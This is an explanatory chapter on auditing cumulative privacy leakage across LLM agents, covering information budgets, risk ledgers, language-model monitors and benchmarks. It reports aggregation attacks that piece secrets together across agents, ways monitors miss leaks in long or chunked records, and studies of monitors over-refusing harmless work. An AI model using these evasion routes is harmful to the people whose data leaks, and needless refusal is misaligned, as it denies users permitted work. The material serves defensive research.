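It is harder to add up leakage when agents pass work to each other. Suppose each agent in a chain has its own confidential file and sends a message to the next agent, and the last one writes the answer. A developer limits what each agent's message may reveal about that agent's own file to ε. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, prove that the final answer of N agents reveals at most this much about all the files together:

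(2^N − 1) × ε

Here ε measures mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces someone's uncertainty about the file. It differs from the ε used in differential privacy. If ε is 0.1 here, the limit is 0.3 for two agents, 3.1 for five and 102.3 for ten.

These numbers are upper limits, and the same assumptions support a much lower one. The final answer reveals at most ε about the last agent's own file. Anything it reveals about the earlier files must have come through the previous agent's message, and rewriting that message can't add information about those files. The same applies to each earlier agent, so each adds at most ε and the total for N agents is at most N × ε, or 0.5 for five agents. The published bound is larger because it includes the earlier agents' leakage again at each step.

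Both limits depend on strong assumptions. The confidential files must be unrelated to each other, earlier files must affect later messages only through the message passed along, and the observer must see only the final answer. Suppose the first agent has a patient's diagnosis and sends a randomly assigned code for it. The second agent looks up the code in a list among its ordinary working files and writes the diagnosis in its answer. The code reveals nothing by itself, and the second agent has no confidential file, so both agents stay within a limit of zero even though the answer reveals the diagnosis. The limits don't apply because the second agent has a list that decodes the message. This is aggregation, as when the rides to 40 Grove Street were combined with the list that identified the clinic, so the theorem leaves out the case that matters most to a cumulative auditor.

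In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on medical exam questions, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri estimated that the average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 in chains of two to 1.05 in chains of five. This suggests that longer chains leak more, but it doesn't confirm the doubling, because the theorem holds each agent's limit fixed and here the leakage per agent grew. Training the agents to reveal less about their own files reduced the averages to 0.06 and 0.14, but also lowered the share of ordinary questions they got right by six percentage points. A company can do this only if it can retrain every agent in the chain.

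### Budgets based on estimated risk

An agent that books a flight has to send the passenger's real name, so noise is no help. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, describe a system that instead estimates how much each release would help someone guess a secret:

cost in bits = log₂(chance of guessing right afterward ÷ chance before)

Each bit of leakage doubles a recipient's chance of guessing correctly, so a release that raises the chance of guessing a customer's employer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250 leaks two bits.

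A language model on the user's own computer labels the sensitive parts of each message and suggests whether to leave each one unchanged, make it vaguer, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or delete it. An ordinary program then checks the labels, looks up a leakage score for each detail in a table, adds the scores, and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on the recipient. In Xie and Li's illustration, this factor is 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for one that may keep records and 4 for one that may be hostile. If the new total would exceed the budget, the program tries a less revealing version.

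In their example, an agent has a budget of 4.0 bits for booking a flight. The passenger's name counts for 1.2 bits and the date of birth for 1.4. The airline needs both and has a factor of 1, so the booking uses 2.6 bits. Sending the same details to a fare-comparison service with a factor of 2 would use 5.2 bits, which the program would not allow.

Xie and Li made up these costs to show the arithmetic, and realistic ones could be much higher. If the date of birth is the secret and could be any day in a 60-year period, disclosing it costs more than 14 bits. A budget of 4.0 would then block every booking. The builder would have to set a much larger budget or decide that the date isn't secret from the airline.

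Xie and Li prove that the recorded charges never exceed the budget, even if an attacker takes control of the language model, because the program does the addition itself. They can only estimate how high the charges should be, by having other models or trained people try to guess the secrets, so a recipient who guesses better may learn more than the ledger shows. The arithmetic guarantees that no total exceeded its budget in 22,585 test runs, so that result doesn't show whether the charges were right. Better evidence is that the system leaked less than five recent defenses on each of five benchmarks, while its agents completed more tasks.

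The estimates are least reliable when releases are combined. The program adds up the estimated leakage from each detail as if the details were unrelated, unless someone has declared that a pair belongs together. For the travel claim, someone would have to declare that an address and the list that explains it reveal more together than separately. People therefore still have to anticipate combinations, which a budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

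The budget also applies to each task separately, so an agent that books ten flights gets 40 bits, even if the same company sees all ten bookings.

### Charging for the rise in risk

A budget can take combinations into account by estimating the risk of the whole record before and after each release. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, do this in one version of a protocol called Minimum-Necessary Communication. Its charge for a new disclosure d is:

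charge = max{0, r(H + d) − r(H)}

H is the history of earlier disclosures, and r is the estimated risk that the recipient can infer the secret from that history. The ledger adds up the charges for everything the agent releases, and the total may not exceed the budget.

Suppose an agent is arranging meetings for someone whose medical treatment must stay private. The budget is 0.5, and the estimated risk starts at zero.

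| Proposed disclosure | Risk afterward | Charge | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free on Tuesday at 3 p.m. | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Release |
| Busy this Thursday morning | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | Release |
| Busy every Thursday morning until June | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | Release |
| Prefers not to travel on Fridays | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Refuse |

The last item looks harmless and has a small charge, but it would take the total over the budget. Xu and colleagues also set a limit for each disclosure. If that limit were 0.2, the agent couldn't release the third item either.

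The formula measures how much the disclosures add to the recipient's knowledge, not how much the recipient knows in the end. If outside information had already put the risk at 0.10, the first item might not raise it. The four disclosures would then add only 0.45 to the ledger, and the agent could release them all, although the final risk would still be 0.55. The total can also exceed the estimated risk, because the ledger adds increases but doesn't subtract decreases. If one message lowers the risk from 0.45 to 0.30 and another raises it to 0.40, the ledger adds 0.10, bringing the total to 0.55 while the estimated risk is only 0.40.

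This protection depends on how accurate r is. If the estimator doesn't recognize that a weekly absence suggests treatment, it will charge too little for the third item, and the secret will get out even if the ledger's arithmetic is correct. The estimator therefore has to detect aggregation, although it can give a degree of risk where a rule would need a yes or no. Refusals can also reveal information under this scheme, because the decision to refuse depends on the content of the message.

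Xu and colleagues tested different budgets on 200 scenarios in which agents work together while keeping some information private, running each scenario with three small language models. They measured leakage as how much the agents' internal messages, tool calls and memory improved an attacker's accuracy compared with seeing only the public result. They tried five kinds of attacker and used the result from the most successful one.

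| Budget | Task success | Worst-case leakage | Runs in which the agent gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.421 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| 1.0 | 0.567 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 2.0 | 0.565 | 0.062 | 0.047 |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased task success from 0.421 to 0.567 but quadrupled leakage from 0.012 to 0.048. Raising it further increased leakage without improving task success. No run exceeded its budget, but this again shows only that the program added correctly. An attacker better at reading the messages than these five could learn more.

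The ledger seems to have contributed less than the limits on each message. Without a ledger, task success was 0.567 and leakage was 0.035. With a ledger and a budget of 0.5, leakage was the same and success was slightly lower. When agents shared everything, leakage was 0.326 and success only 0.373. The ledger reduced leakage further only when the budget was tight enough to make the agents fail more often. The tasks were short, however, and a ledger should matter more when disclosures build up over months.

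### Limiting reuse and delegating to a broker

A contract sets those limits on each message. The application's developer lists several possible disclosures for each situation, such as a full explanation, a summary with details removed, or one free time slot. The software discards any that are forbidden or insufficient for the task, then sends the one with the lowest estimated risk. The contract also states who may receive the disclosure, for what purpose and for how long, and whether they may forward it, log it or save it to memory. Anything an agent derives from the disclosure has the same limits or stricter ones.

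This makes it harder for disclosures to accumulate. If a free time slot expires after one turn and nobody may save it, another agent can't combine it with next month's messages. Xu and colleagues sent the same text with and without enforced limits. Without enforcement, 99.9% of the forbidden uses went through, compared with 0.4% with it. Enforcement still let 99.6% of permitted messages through. The software can only control systems it monitors, so a time slot that a person has read should stay on that person's ledger after it expires.

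In some tasks, every disclosure the agent could make is unsafe. The agent can then give up, ask the user for permission, or pass the private information to a trusted broker. Like the separate program that calculated the $42 travel payment, the broker returns only a permitted result. In 400 cases designed to include such tasks, agents with a ledger but no broker succeeded 64.1% of the time and exposed forbidden information in 2.9% of cases. With a broker, they succeeded 80.4% of the time and exposed it in 1.6%.

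The broker was less useful in the 200 scenarios, where it reduced leakage from 0.026 to 0.017 but also reduced task success from 0.473 to 0.378. Xu and colleagues found that the coordinating agent often couldn't fit the broker's short reply into its plan. A broker also has to see the private information.

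## Using a language model to judge the accumulated record

Written rules would miss the remark that Priya "can finally stop complaining about Tom", but a language model that has read the earlier emails about pay could probably work out what it means. A builder can therefore show a language model the ledger and ask whether the next item would let the recipient infer a protected fact. This covers many more inferences than written rules do, but nobody can list in advance which ones.

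### What the monitor reads and what it decides

A language-model monitor needs the policy, the recipient's history and the proposed release. Suppose the agent preparing the travel claim must not learn about anyone's medical treatment. The history contains the four rides to 40 Grove Street, and the proposed release is the company's rate list. The monitor has to decide whether someone who has seen the rides could infer a treatment after reading the list.

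The simplest design is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that reads all this and answers the question directly. Another is a simulated adversary, in which the auditor tells a model to play the recipient and guess the secret from the record, then blocks the release if the guess is too accurate. The third is a trained classifier, usually a small model that learns from labeled examples to estimate the probability of a leak.

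Simulated adversaries come mainly from research on anonymizing text. In *GRASP* (2026), which credits the approach to Staab and colleagues, one model reads a text and guesses facts about its writer, such as age, location and occupation, with a confidence score for each. A second model edits the text to remove the clues behind those guesses, and the first guesses again. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses examples from this loop to train a small model that can guess, edit, and check that the text has kept its meaning. A cumulative auditor would have to show the guesser the ledger along with the new text. The editor could change only the new text, because the recipient already has the rest.

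If an auditor that knows the secret blocks a release only when the adversary guesses correctly, a recipient who made the same guess would learn from the refusal that the guess was right. Blocking whenever the adversary is confident, whether or not its guess is right, reduces this problem but also blocks some harmless releases.

### Agents that each hold one piece

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested language models prompted to act as judges in systems where each agent holds a different table. In its example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims that show diagnosed conditions. Someone who questions all three can work out that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, has no diagnosed heart condition, and is probably worried about his heart.

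The researchers built 119 scenarios, some with sensitive conclusions and some with harmless ones that also require answers from several agents. The attacker was always the model Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan for what to find out. This is close to a worst case, because the attacker never failed for lack of a strategy.

The defending agents used six methods. In the first and most basic, an agent reasoned step by step about each query but knew only its own table. In the second, it also knew which combination of facts was sensitive, and in the third, it also knew what the attacker had asked before. In the fourth, the agent reasoned about what the questioner was trying to find out. In the fifth, one agent voted several times on each query and refused if any vote was against answering. In the sixth, the agents shared with each other their past exchanges with the questioner,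 and any of them could veto an answer. Each cell gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, then the percentage of benign scenarios that succeeded.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1, 68.9 | 34.1, 65.9 | 70.5, 63.6 |
| Plus the sensitive combination | 35.8, 76.4 | 33.7, 67.3 | 75.9, 64.4 |
| Plus the query history | 29.8, 64.4 | 39.1, 73.9 | 92.1, 64.0 |
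| Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 88.8, 57.1 | 96.6, 52.9 | 94.2, 61.6 |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1, 57.4 | 92.7, 61.0 | 81.1, 65.6 |
| Shared histories with a veto | 86.5, 70.2 | 89.9, 69.7 | 88.0, 66.3 |

The weak results for basic reasoning still overstate how well it protects secrets, because Patil and colleagues count a sensitive scenario as blocked whenever the attacker ends up without the secret, even if the attacker simply made a mistake. With Qwen3-32B as the defender, the questioner failed in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios and 31.1% of benign ones. With Gemini, both figures were 34.1%. The defenders don't seem to have distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones at all.

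Adding the sensitive combination and the history hardly helped these two models, so a ledger is of little use to a monitor that doesn't reason about it properly. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. The prompt that Patil and colleagues print for this defense gives the agent two choices, answering the query or asking another agent. The prompt about the questioner's aims has the agent judge directly whether the questions add up to a forbidden combination. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction alone.

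Agents that reasoned about the questioner's aims blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive scenarios, but their success rate on benign ones fell to between 53% and 62%. The prompt tells the agent to report anyone who seems to be collecting "all/most" of a combination, so the agent can refuse well before the last piece. In one scenario, the attacker wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Agents using this method refused to release any of the payment records, personal details or approvals. Agents that shared their histories released the payment records but refused the other two, which still kept the attacker from identifying anyone.

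Sharing histories blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive scenarios, while benign success stayed between 66% and 70%, about the same as with basic reasoning. This seems to be the best compromise for the two weaker models. GPT-5 did about as well with only the sensitive combination and the query history, and newer models may need even less help. But no method was reliable. Gemini with shared histories did best, and its agents both blocked the sensitive conclusion and allowed the matching benign one in only 61.8% of pairs.

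Sharing also has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Each defending agent sees what the others have told the attacker, so it may end up with all the pieces of the secret. This is fine if the policy only bars the attacker from learning the secret, but not if it also bars the agents.

In every method except basic reasoning, someone had already told the agents which combination was dangerous. An ordinary program could enforce such a policy once each question had been matched to a table. The experiment therefore shows that language models can notice someone approaching a known dangerous combination, but not that they can discover one nobody has listed.

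### Training an agent to leak less

*MosaicLeaks* comes closer to testing this, because it lists the protected facts but not the combinations that reveal them. It has 1,001 research tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer helps find the next. Most chains mix a company's private documents with public web pages. The observer might be a search provider that sees the agent's web searches in order but not the documents or the final answer.

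In one example, an agent searches the web twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a web search for the next question. No single search states that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who reads them in order can guess it.

A language model acts as the observer to measure leakage. It tries to answer specific questions about the company and, separately, to make true claims about it without seeing those questions. A task counts as a leak if any answer or claim is at least partly right. This evaluation was too resource-intensive to run throughout training, so the researchers trained a classifier based on Qwen3-4B to imitate it. The classifier reads a list of searches and the relevant private facts, then estimates the probability of a leak, P.

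For each new batch of searches, w, the classifier calculates two costs:

direct cost = max{0, P(w) − 0.5}

added cost = max{0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)}

W contains the recent searches, including the new batch. The direct cost measures how much the batch leaks by itself, and the added cost measures how much it adds to the leakage from the earlier searches. Suppose the earlier searches score 0.55, the new batch scores 0.20, and together they score 0.85. The direct cost is zero and the added cost is 0.30. The penalty is the larger of the two, 0.30, even though the new searches look harmless by themselves.

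Like the estimated-risk budgets in the previous section, the penalty applies to increases in risk. But W goes back only to the start of the previous question in the chain, so the penalty can miss a connection with something the agent searched for before that.

The researchers used this penalty in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. The agent, also based on Qwen3-4B, earned reward for finding the right documents and lost some of it if its searches leaked information.

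| Agent | Tasks solved | Tasks with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for the task alone | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for the task alone made leakage worse, partly because the agent searched more. The agent trained with the privacy penalty also searched more than the untrained agent, 5.1 times per task instead of 3.8, but it worded its searches differently. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. Telling the untrained agent to protect privacy reduced leakage only to 25.5%, and similar instructions also had weak effects in TOP-Bench.

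Both penalties were necessary. Leakage was 15.1% when the researchers used only the direct penalty, and 14.5% when they penalized only what a batch added beyond its own score and the score of the earlier searches.

The classifier helped train the agent but did not check its searches afterward, so these results don't show how well it would work as a live gate. On test examples, it caught 76.3% of the leaking search records, and 62.5% of its alarms were correct. It would also have blocked about 19% of the harmless records, a figure calculated from these results and the makeup of the test set. Training can tolerate such errors because they partly average out over many attempts, but each leak that a live gate misses is a disclosure. Training the classifier still helped, since the same small model flagged almost every record before training.

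A simple software filter that removed every name from the trained agent's searches cut leakage to 1.1%, though the agent then solved only 52.6% of the tasks. The researchers ran these tests on a company they had kept out of the training data, but the benchmark covers only three invented companies.

### Judging database requests

A language model can also judge database queries that Audit Expert can't represent, such as a request for employees in order of salary. *SAFENLIDB* trains one model to decide whether a question is safe and to translate it into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The model reads the database's structure, a policy in ordinary language, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. Suppose the policy forbids linking students' names to learning disabilities. A user who already has a list of all students could ask for those without a learning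 disability and compare the lists to find out who has one, so the model should refuse the second request.

The model decides whether to refuse a query without seeing the new answer or any earlier ones. Its developers also trained it on synthetic databases, so its refusals can't depend on the confidential data. If the recipient knows the policy, the model seems to meet the conditions for a simulatable monitor, and few other language-model monitors meet them.

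The developers used a larger model to generate 28,883 training conversations, covering nine kinds of attack and harmless requests that resemble them. Each conversation included an explanation of both the safety decision and the SQL. The model being trained then wrote several answers to each request and learned to prefer those that got both right.

The developers tested two small models on ShieldSQL, a benchmark of 540 conversations. Training raised the accuracy of the Llama 3 8B model from 52.4% to 84.6% and that of the Qwen2.5 7B model from 69.1% to 81.9%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 79.1%. On SecureSQL, an older benchmark, the trained models scored only 64.4% and 63.1%, and GPT-4o scored 60.2%. Random guessing would score 50% on either benchmark. ShieldSQL comes from the same generator as the training data, so the SecureSQL scores are probably a better guide to performance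 on an unfamiliar database.

GPT-4o did worst when the user hid the important queries among unrelated ones, catching 41.7% of these attacks. Most methods also became less accurate as conversations got longer. The trained models were steadier, but their training conversations had no more than three questions.

### Choosing a threshold from past runs

A monitor that returns a score also needs a threshold for blocking. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, set it by replaying logged runs of an agent. For each possible threshold, they check how many runs would have caused harm before the gate stopped them. They then choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies:

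(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of logged runs and α is the largest share of harmful runs the builder will accept. With 492 runs and a limit of 5%, the replay may contain at most 23 harmful runs. If future runs come from the same mix as the logged ones, the expected share of harmful runs will be no more than 5%. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a particular batch can exceed the limit. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who learns how the gate works and changes tactics.

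It is important to count harmful runs rather than harmful steps. If every run contains 19 harmless steps and one leak, only 5% of the steps are harmful, but 100% of the runs are. In three of the four settings Yu and colleagues report, a gate with a limit on harmful steps allowed as many harmful runs as no gate.

The scorer in G-CARB adds fixed weights for certain features instead of using a language model. For example, it adds 0.25 if the next action would send something outside the system and 0.52 if a chain of earlier steps connects that action to a private source. G-CARB uses a graph similar to the one in PCAS to find these chains from shared identifiers and identical text, and the scorer uses only the relevant steps.

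Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with 984 runs from each of two Qwen models. Without a gate, 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 runs caused harm. All the gates with a limit on harmful runs kept the average below it, but they also stopped a lot of useful work. At a limit of 5%, they stopped nearly every Qwen3 run. With Qwen2.5, G-CARB let the agent finish about 10 percentage points more tasks than a gate that scored the whole history. But a gate that scored randomly selected earlier steps did about as well, and it let the agent finish only 16.8% of tasks, compared with 43.6% without a gate.

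Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading less, since unrelated private files can raise the score. The choice of steps mattered more in artificial runs that Yu and colleagues designed to be misleading. There, G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless runs, while the random selection stopped two-thirds of the harmless ones.

A builder could use the same procedure with a score from a language model, as long as the model always gives the same record the same score. The builder also needs an accurate count of past harm. Yu and colleagues detect private data by looking for exact marker text in outgoing messages. Both the scorer and the count could therefore miss a paraphrased leak, and the threshold would look safer than it is.

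### Long records

A monitor may overlook a warning sign when the record contains a lot of harmless text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 models designed to detect unsafe content on short harmful passages hidden in Wikipedia text. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of harmful passages the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. Detection fell only from 85% to 68% when copies of the harmful passage replaced the Wikipedia text, so the main problem was the harmless text rather than the length.

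Splitting the text into chunks improved detection, but each of these passages was harmful by itself. A cumulative auditor looks for items that are dangerous only together. If the rides to 40 Grove Street are in one chunk and the rate list is in another, a monitor that reads the chunks separately will miss the connection.

Another option is to keep only the most important fragments. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found that a monitor reading the full log lost about half its ability to catch attacks on a harder test set, but remained effective when it read a short selection of the most suspicious fragments. This works if the fragments look suspicious when they arrive. The rides might not, because their significance becomes clear only when the rate list explains the address.

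Confirmations are one kind of fragment worth keeping. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns where another agent asked them to confirm something, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. A reply of "yes, that's right" looks harmless on its own in a log, so the monitor has to keep the question with it.

### Inferences that only the recipient can make

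A monitor can't reliably block an inference that it can't make itself. *MosaicLeaks* checked its results by replacing StepFun-3.5-Flash, the model that had played the observer, with Claude Opus 4.7. On the same 100 tasks, measured leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained agent and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the agent with privacy training. The training still helped, but StepFun had missed about half the leakage that Opus found in the trained agent's searches.

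The monitor should therefore be at least as capable as the recipient. Even then, the recipient can save what it has received and reread it later with a better model. It may also have background knowledge that the monitor lacks.

A monitor that reads only text can miss information that leaks in other ways. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can refuse in words to reveal a secret while other measurable properties of its output still depend on the secret. An attacker reconstructed large secret numbers by combining these properties across many answers.

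High scores for language-model judges often come from tests that are easier than judging an accumulated record. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations, but both counted a leak only when the agent had revealed a secret completely and explicitly. This agreement shows that the judge can recognize a stated secret, but not that it can tell when several remarks together reveal one.

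### Inconsistent verdicts

The same monitor can give different verdicts on the same record, even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four models ten times each on identical inputs and found that between 0.13% and about 10% of each model's verdicts changed. Among the cases where the main model's verdict ever varied, the rate was about 40%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two other models at temperature zero. The rates for a privacy monitor could differ because Ayyagari's models rated answers rather than disclosures, but borderline cases matter most when a recipient can keep retrying.

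Models also disagree with each other, so changing the model behind a monitor can change how it applies the policy. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 judged how much each of 223,872 outputs disclosed and chose the same level for 82.7% of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) found that models tend to rate texts as more sensitive than people do, which would lead to unnecessary refusals.

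Taking several votes can make the decision steadier, but the error rates depend on how the auditor combines them. Suppose a monitor wrongly allows 20% of dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones, and its votes are independent. If any one of three votes can block a release, 0.8% of dangerous releases get through, but the monitor blocks 27% of harmless ones. A majority vote lets through about 10% of dangerous releases and blocks about 3% of harmless ones. In practice, votes from the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the improvement is usually smaller.

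### Cost and access to the secrets

Rereading the whole ledger before every release soon takes a lot of computation. If each release adds 500 words, the monitor reads about 2.5 million words over 100 releases and 250 million over 1,000. Having five agents vote multiplies this by five, and a simulated adversary may need several rounds of guessing and editing for each release. A small classifier reduces the computation per check, and a scorer like the one in G-CARB doesn't use a language model.

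The monitor also needs access to sensitive information. It reads the ledger, the policy and often the protected facts themselves, as the MosaicLeaks classifier does. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives all of it. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) argues for running the model locally because this exposure is certain, whereas the inference the monitor is meant to prevent is only possible.

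A monitor that knows a secret can also reveal it by accident. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write about something else. The word never appeared, but other models could often identify it from related themes in the writing. Telling the writers to avoid anything associated with the word didn't solve the problem, because the avoidance was itself a clue. A monitor that explains its refusals or suggests a vaguer answer, as the agents with a veto could do in Patil and colleagues' study, could leak a secret in the same way, so the fixed refusal message described earlier is safer.

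The models with three and eight billion parameters did not leak the word in this way, but those with 12 billion or more leaked it at high rates. A small model is also cheaper and easier to run locally, but it is more likely to miss an inference that a stronger recipient can make.

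## Testing an auditor and counting its mistakes

An auditor can fail by letting a secret out or by blocking harmless work. Making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common, so a test has to count both. It also has to measure what the ledger catches that a simpler check would miss, to show whether the ledger is worth keeping.

### A test procedure

The builder should decide what counts as a pass before running any tests, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to pick a threshold that makes them look good. For the payroll tool, the criteria might be that at most 1% of attempts to learn a salary succeed and that honest users finish at least 95% of their reports. Muttineni and colleagues wrote their criteria for the AI tutor into the code before each run and didn't change them afterward. Any tuning should use different cases from the test. *When Agents Talk, Secrets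 Travel*, for example, describes a filter for messages between agents that was tuned on 80 scenarios and tested on the other 405.

Each harmful combination in the test needs a harmless one that resembles it. In the travel claim, the harmful case combines rides to 40 Grove Street with a list that identifies the address as a cancer clinic. In the harmless case, the list identifies the address as a client's office. An auditor that blocks both is reacting to address lists in general. In tests by Azarafrooz, three monitors wrongly flagged 21% to 64% of harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, but 0% to 21% of ordinary ones.

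The builder then runs the same cases through four versions of the system. For the two payroll totals that reveal a salary, the results should look like this:

| Version | Both totals in one reply | Totals in two replies | Totals in two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| Check on each reply | Stops | Leaks | Leaks |
| Check on each session | Stops | Stops | Leaks |
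| Cumulative check | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The difference between the last two rows is how much the ledger adds. It can be zero, as it was for split requests in the live tutoring test.

Replaying recorded requests keeps the comparison fair, but a real attacker would react to being refused. The builder should also run a live attacker that knows the policy, sees every refusal and can reword the request or start a new session. The builder can check whether refusals reveal anything by sending the same requests to two copies of the data that differ only in the secret. If the auditor refuses at different points, its refusals depend on the secret.

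*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* used pairs like these to test whether a secret affects an agent's behavior even when the agent never discloses it. After five turns, a classifier could tell the two members of a pair apart 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers didn't count this as a leak, partly because they had always generated the same member of each pair first, a problem they could have avoided by randomizing the order.

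A test report should give the leak rate alongside the share of honest work completed. In the message-filter test, a system that blacked out everything it recognized as sensitive left 28.3% of the protected values exposed to recipients who weren't allowed to have them. The new filter, which first checks who the recipient is, left 29.25% exposed. The leak rates are nearly equal, but the new filter delivered 94.1% of the values that recipients were entitled to, while the first system delivered only 20.5%. The exact gap is uncertain because the test included only 303 such values, all in 10 of the 405 scenarios.

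The number of cases limits what a test can show. If no secret leaks in 60 independent attempts, the true leak rate could still be nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### When leaks are rare

Tests usually contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but in ordinary use nearly every release is harmless. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 releases, of which 100 would complete a protected inference. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful releases and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 90 harmful releases and 19,998 harmless ones.

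| Release | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would complete a protected inference | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |

Only about one in 223 of the blocked releases was dangerous. The monitor judges about 98% of all releases correctly, but one that never blocked anything would be correct about 99.99% of the time.

If the monitor blocks releases automatically, false blocks soon disrupt ordinary work. An agent that needs 20 releases to finish a task has about a 33% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. The company would block 222 harmless releases for each leak it prevents. That may be worth it if the leak would reveal a medical diagnosis, but hardly if it would reveal a project's start date.

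If people review the alarms instead, 20,088 alarms at two minutes each take about 670 hours and turn up 90 leaks. A reviewer who sees hundreds of false alarms for every real one may also start approving them without reading closely. A slower, more careful automatic check could go through the alarms first. If it kept 90% of the real leaks and cleared 95% of the false alarms, people would read about 1,081 cases, of which 81 would be real, but nine more leaks would get through.

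The builder can also raise the threshold for blocking. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60 of the 100 leaks but blocks 0.1% of harmless releases, or about 1,000. Going back to the looser setting would stop 30 more leaks and block about 19,000 more harmless releases, or about 633 for each extra leak. This figure is a better basis for choosing between the two settings than the looser setting's average of 222 per leak, which understates how many harmless releases are blocked to stop each extra leak.

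The monitor's false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of its blocks to be justified while it still catches 90 leaks. A test could show this with reasonable confidence only if the monitor wrongly blocked none of about 33,000 harmless cases, far more than the tests described here contain.

A better remedy is to use the monitor only where a leak is plausible. Suppose a quick search of the ledger shows that 10,000 of the releases would go to recipients who already hold part of a sensitive combination, and that these include all 100 dangerous releases. The same monitor would then stop 90 leaks and 198 harmless releases, so nearly a third of its blocks would be justified. However, the search has to identify which combinations are sensitive, because the monitor will never check a dangerous release that the search misses.

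### Secrets that agents state and secrets that follow

The October 2026 study *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* is the most direct test so far of whether disclosure builds up during a conversation between agents. The table breaks down by turn the study's 311 first-time disclosures in the agents' behavior.

| Turns | Runs that first disclosed a value | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
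| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

This supports the researchers' conclusion that disclosure didn't steadily accumulate. But they scripted each turn after the first as one of eight types, such as handing over a task or asking another agent to confirm something. Requests for confirmation produced about 85% of the first-time disclosures across all channels, so the early peak may partly reflect where the script put those requests.

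These figures count direct disclosures, in which an agent states or paraphrases the protected value. The researchers also tested whether a language model could infer the value from messages that don't contain it, using a single message channel, two channels together, or what two agents had seen between them. The model seemed to succeed in 550 of 179,098 checks, but human reviewers rejected all 550. In some cases an agent had already seen the value word for word, and in many others the model had inferred a wrong value.

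That result is unsurprising given the secrets in the test, which included Social Security numbers, phone numbers and account numbers. These can rarely be inferred from other facts. In TOP-Bench, the conclusions can be inferred from a few tool results, and agents usually stated them. So the zero in this study doesn't suggest that inference is rare for secrets like a salary or an illness.

A cumulative check adds little when a secret can leak only if an agent states it. An auditor can catch a Social Security number in a message without knowing what came before, and to catch a confirmation it needs only the preceding question. The message filter failed mostly because it didn't recognize secrets. It had never flagged 95.5% of the values it left exposed, and a longer history wouldn't have fixed that. The filter missed contextual facts such as diagnoses and legal strategies most often, leaving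 55.7% of them exposed, compared with 23.3% of identifiers and other values with a fixed format.

The ledger is worth keeping when the secret can be inferred from other items and the recipient can collect them over time. A builder could therefore check each message on its own for account numbers, and use the ledger to check across messages for salaries, diagnoses and planned mergers. The study did not cover separate sessions, where a ledger matters most.

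### How the attacker and the judge change the result

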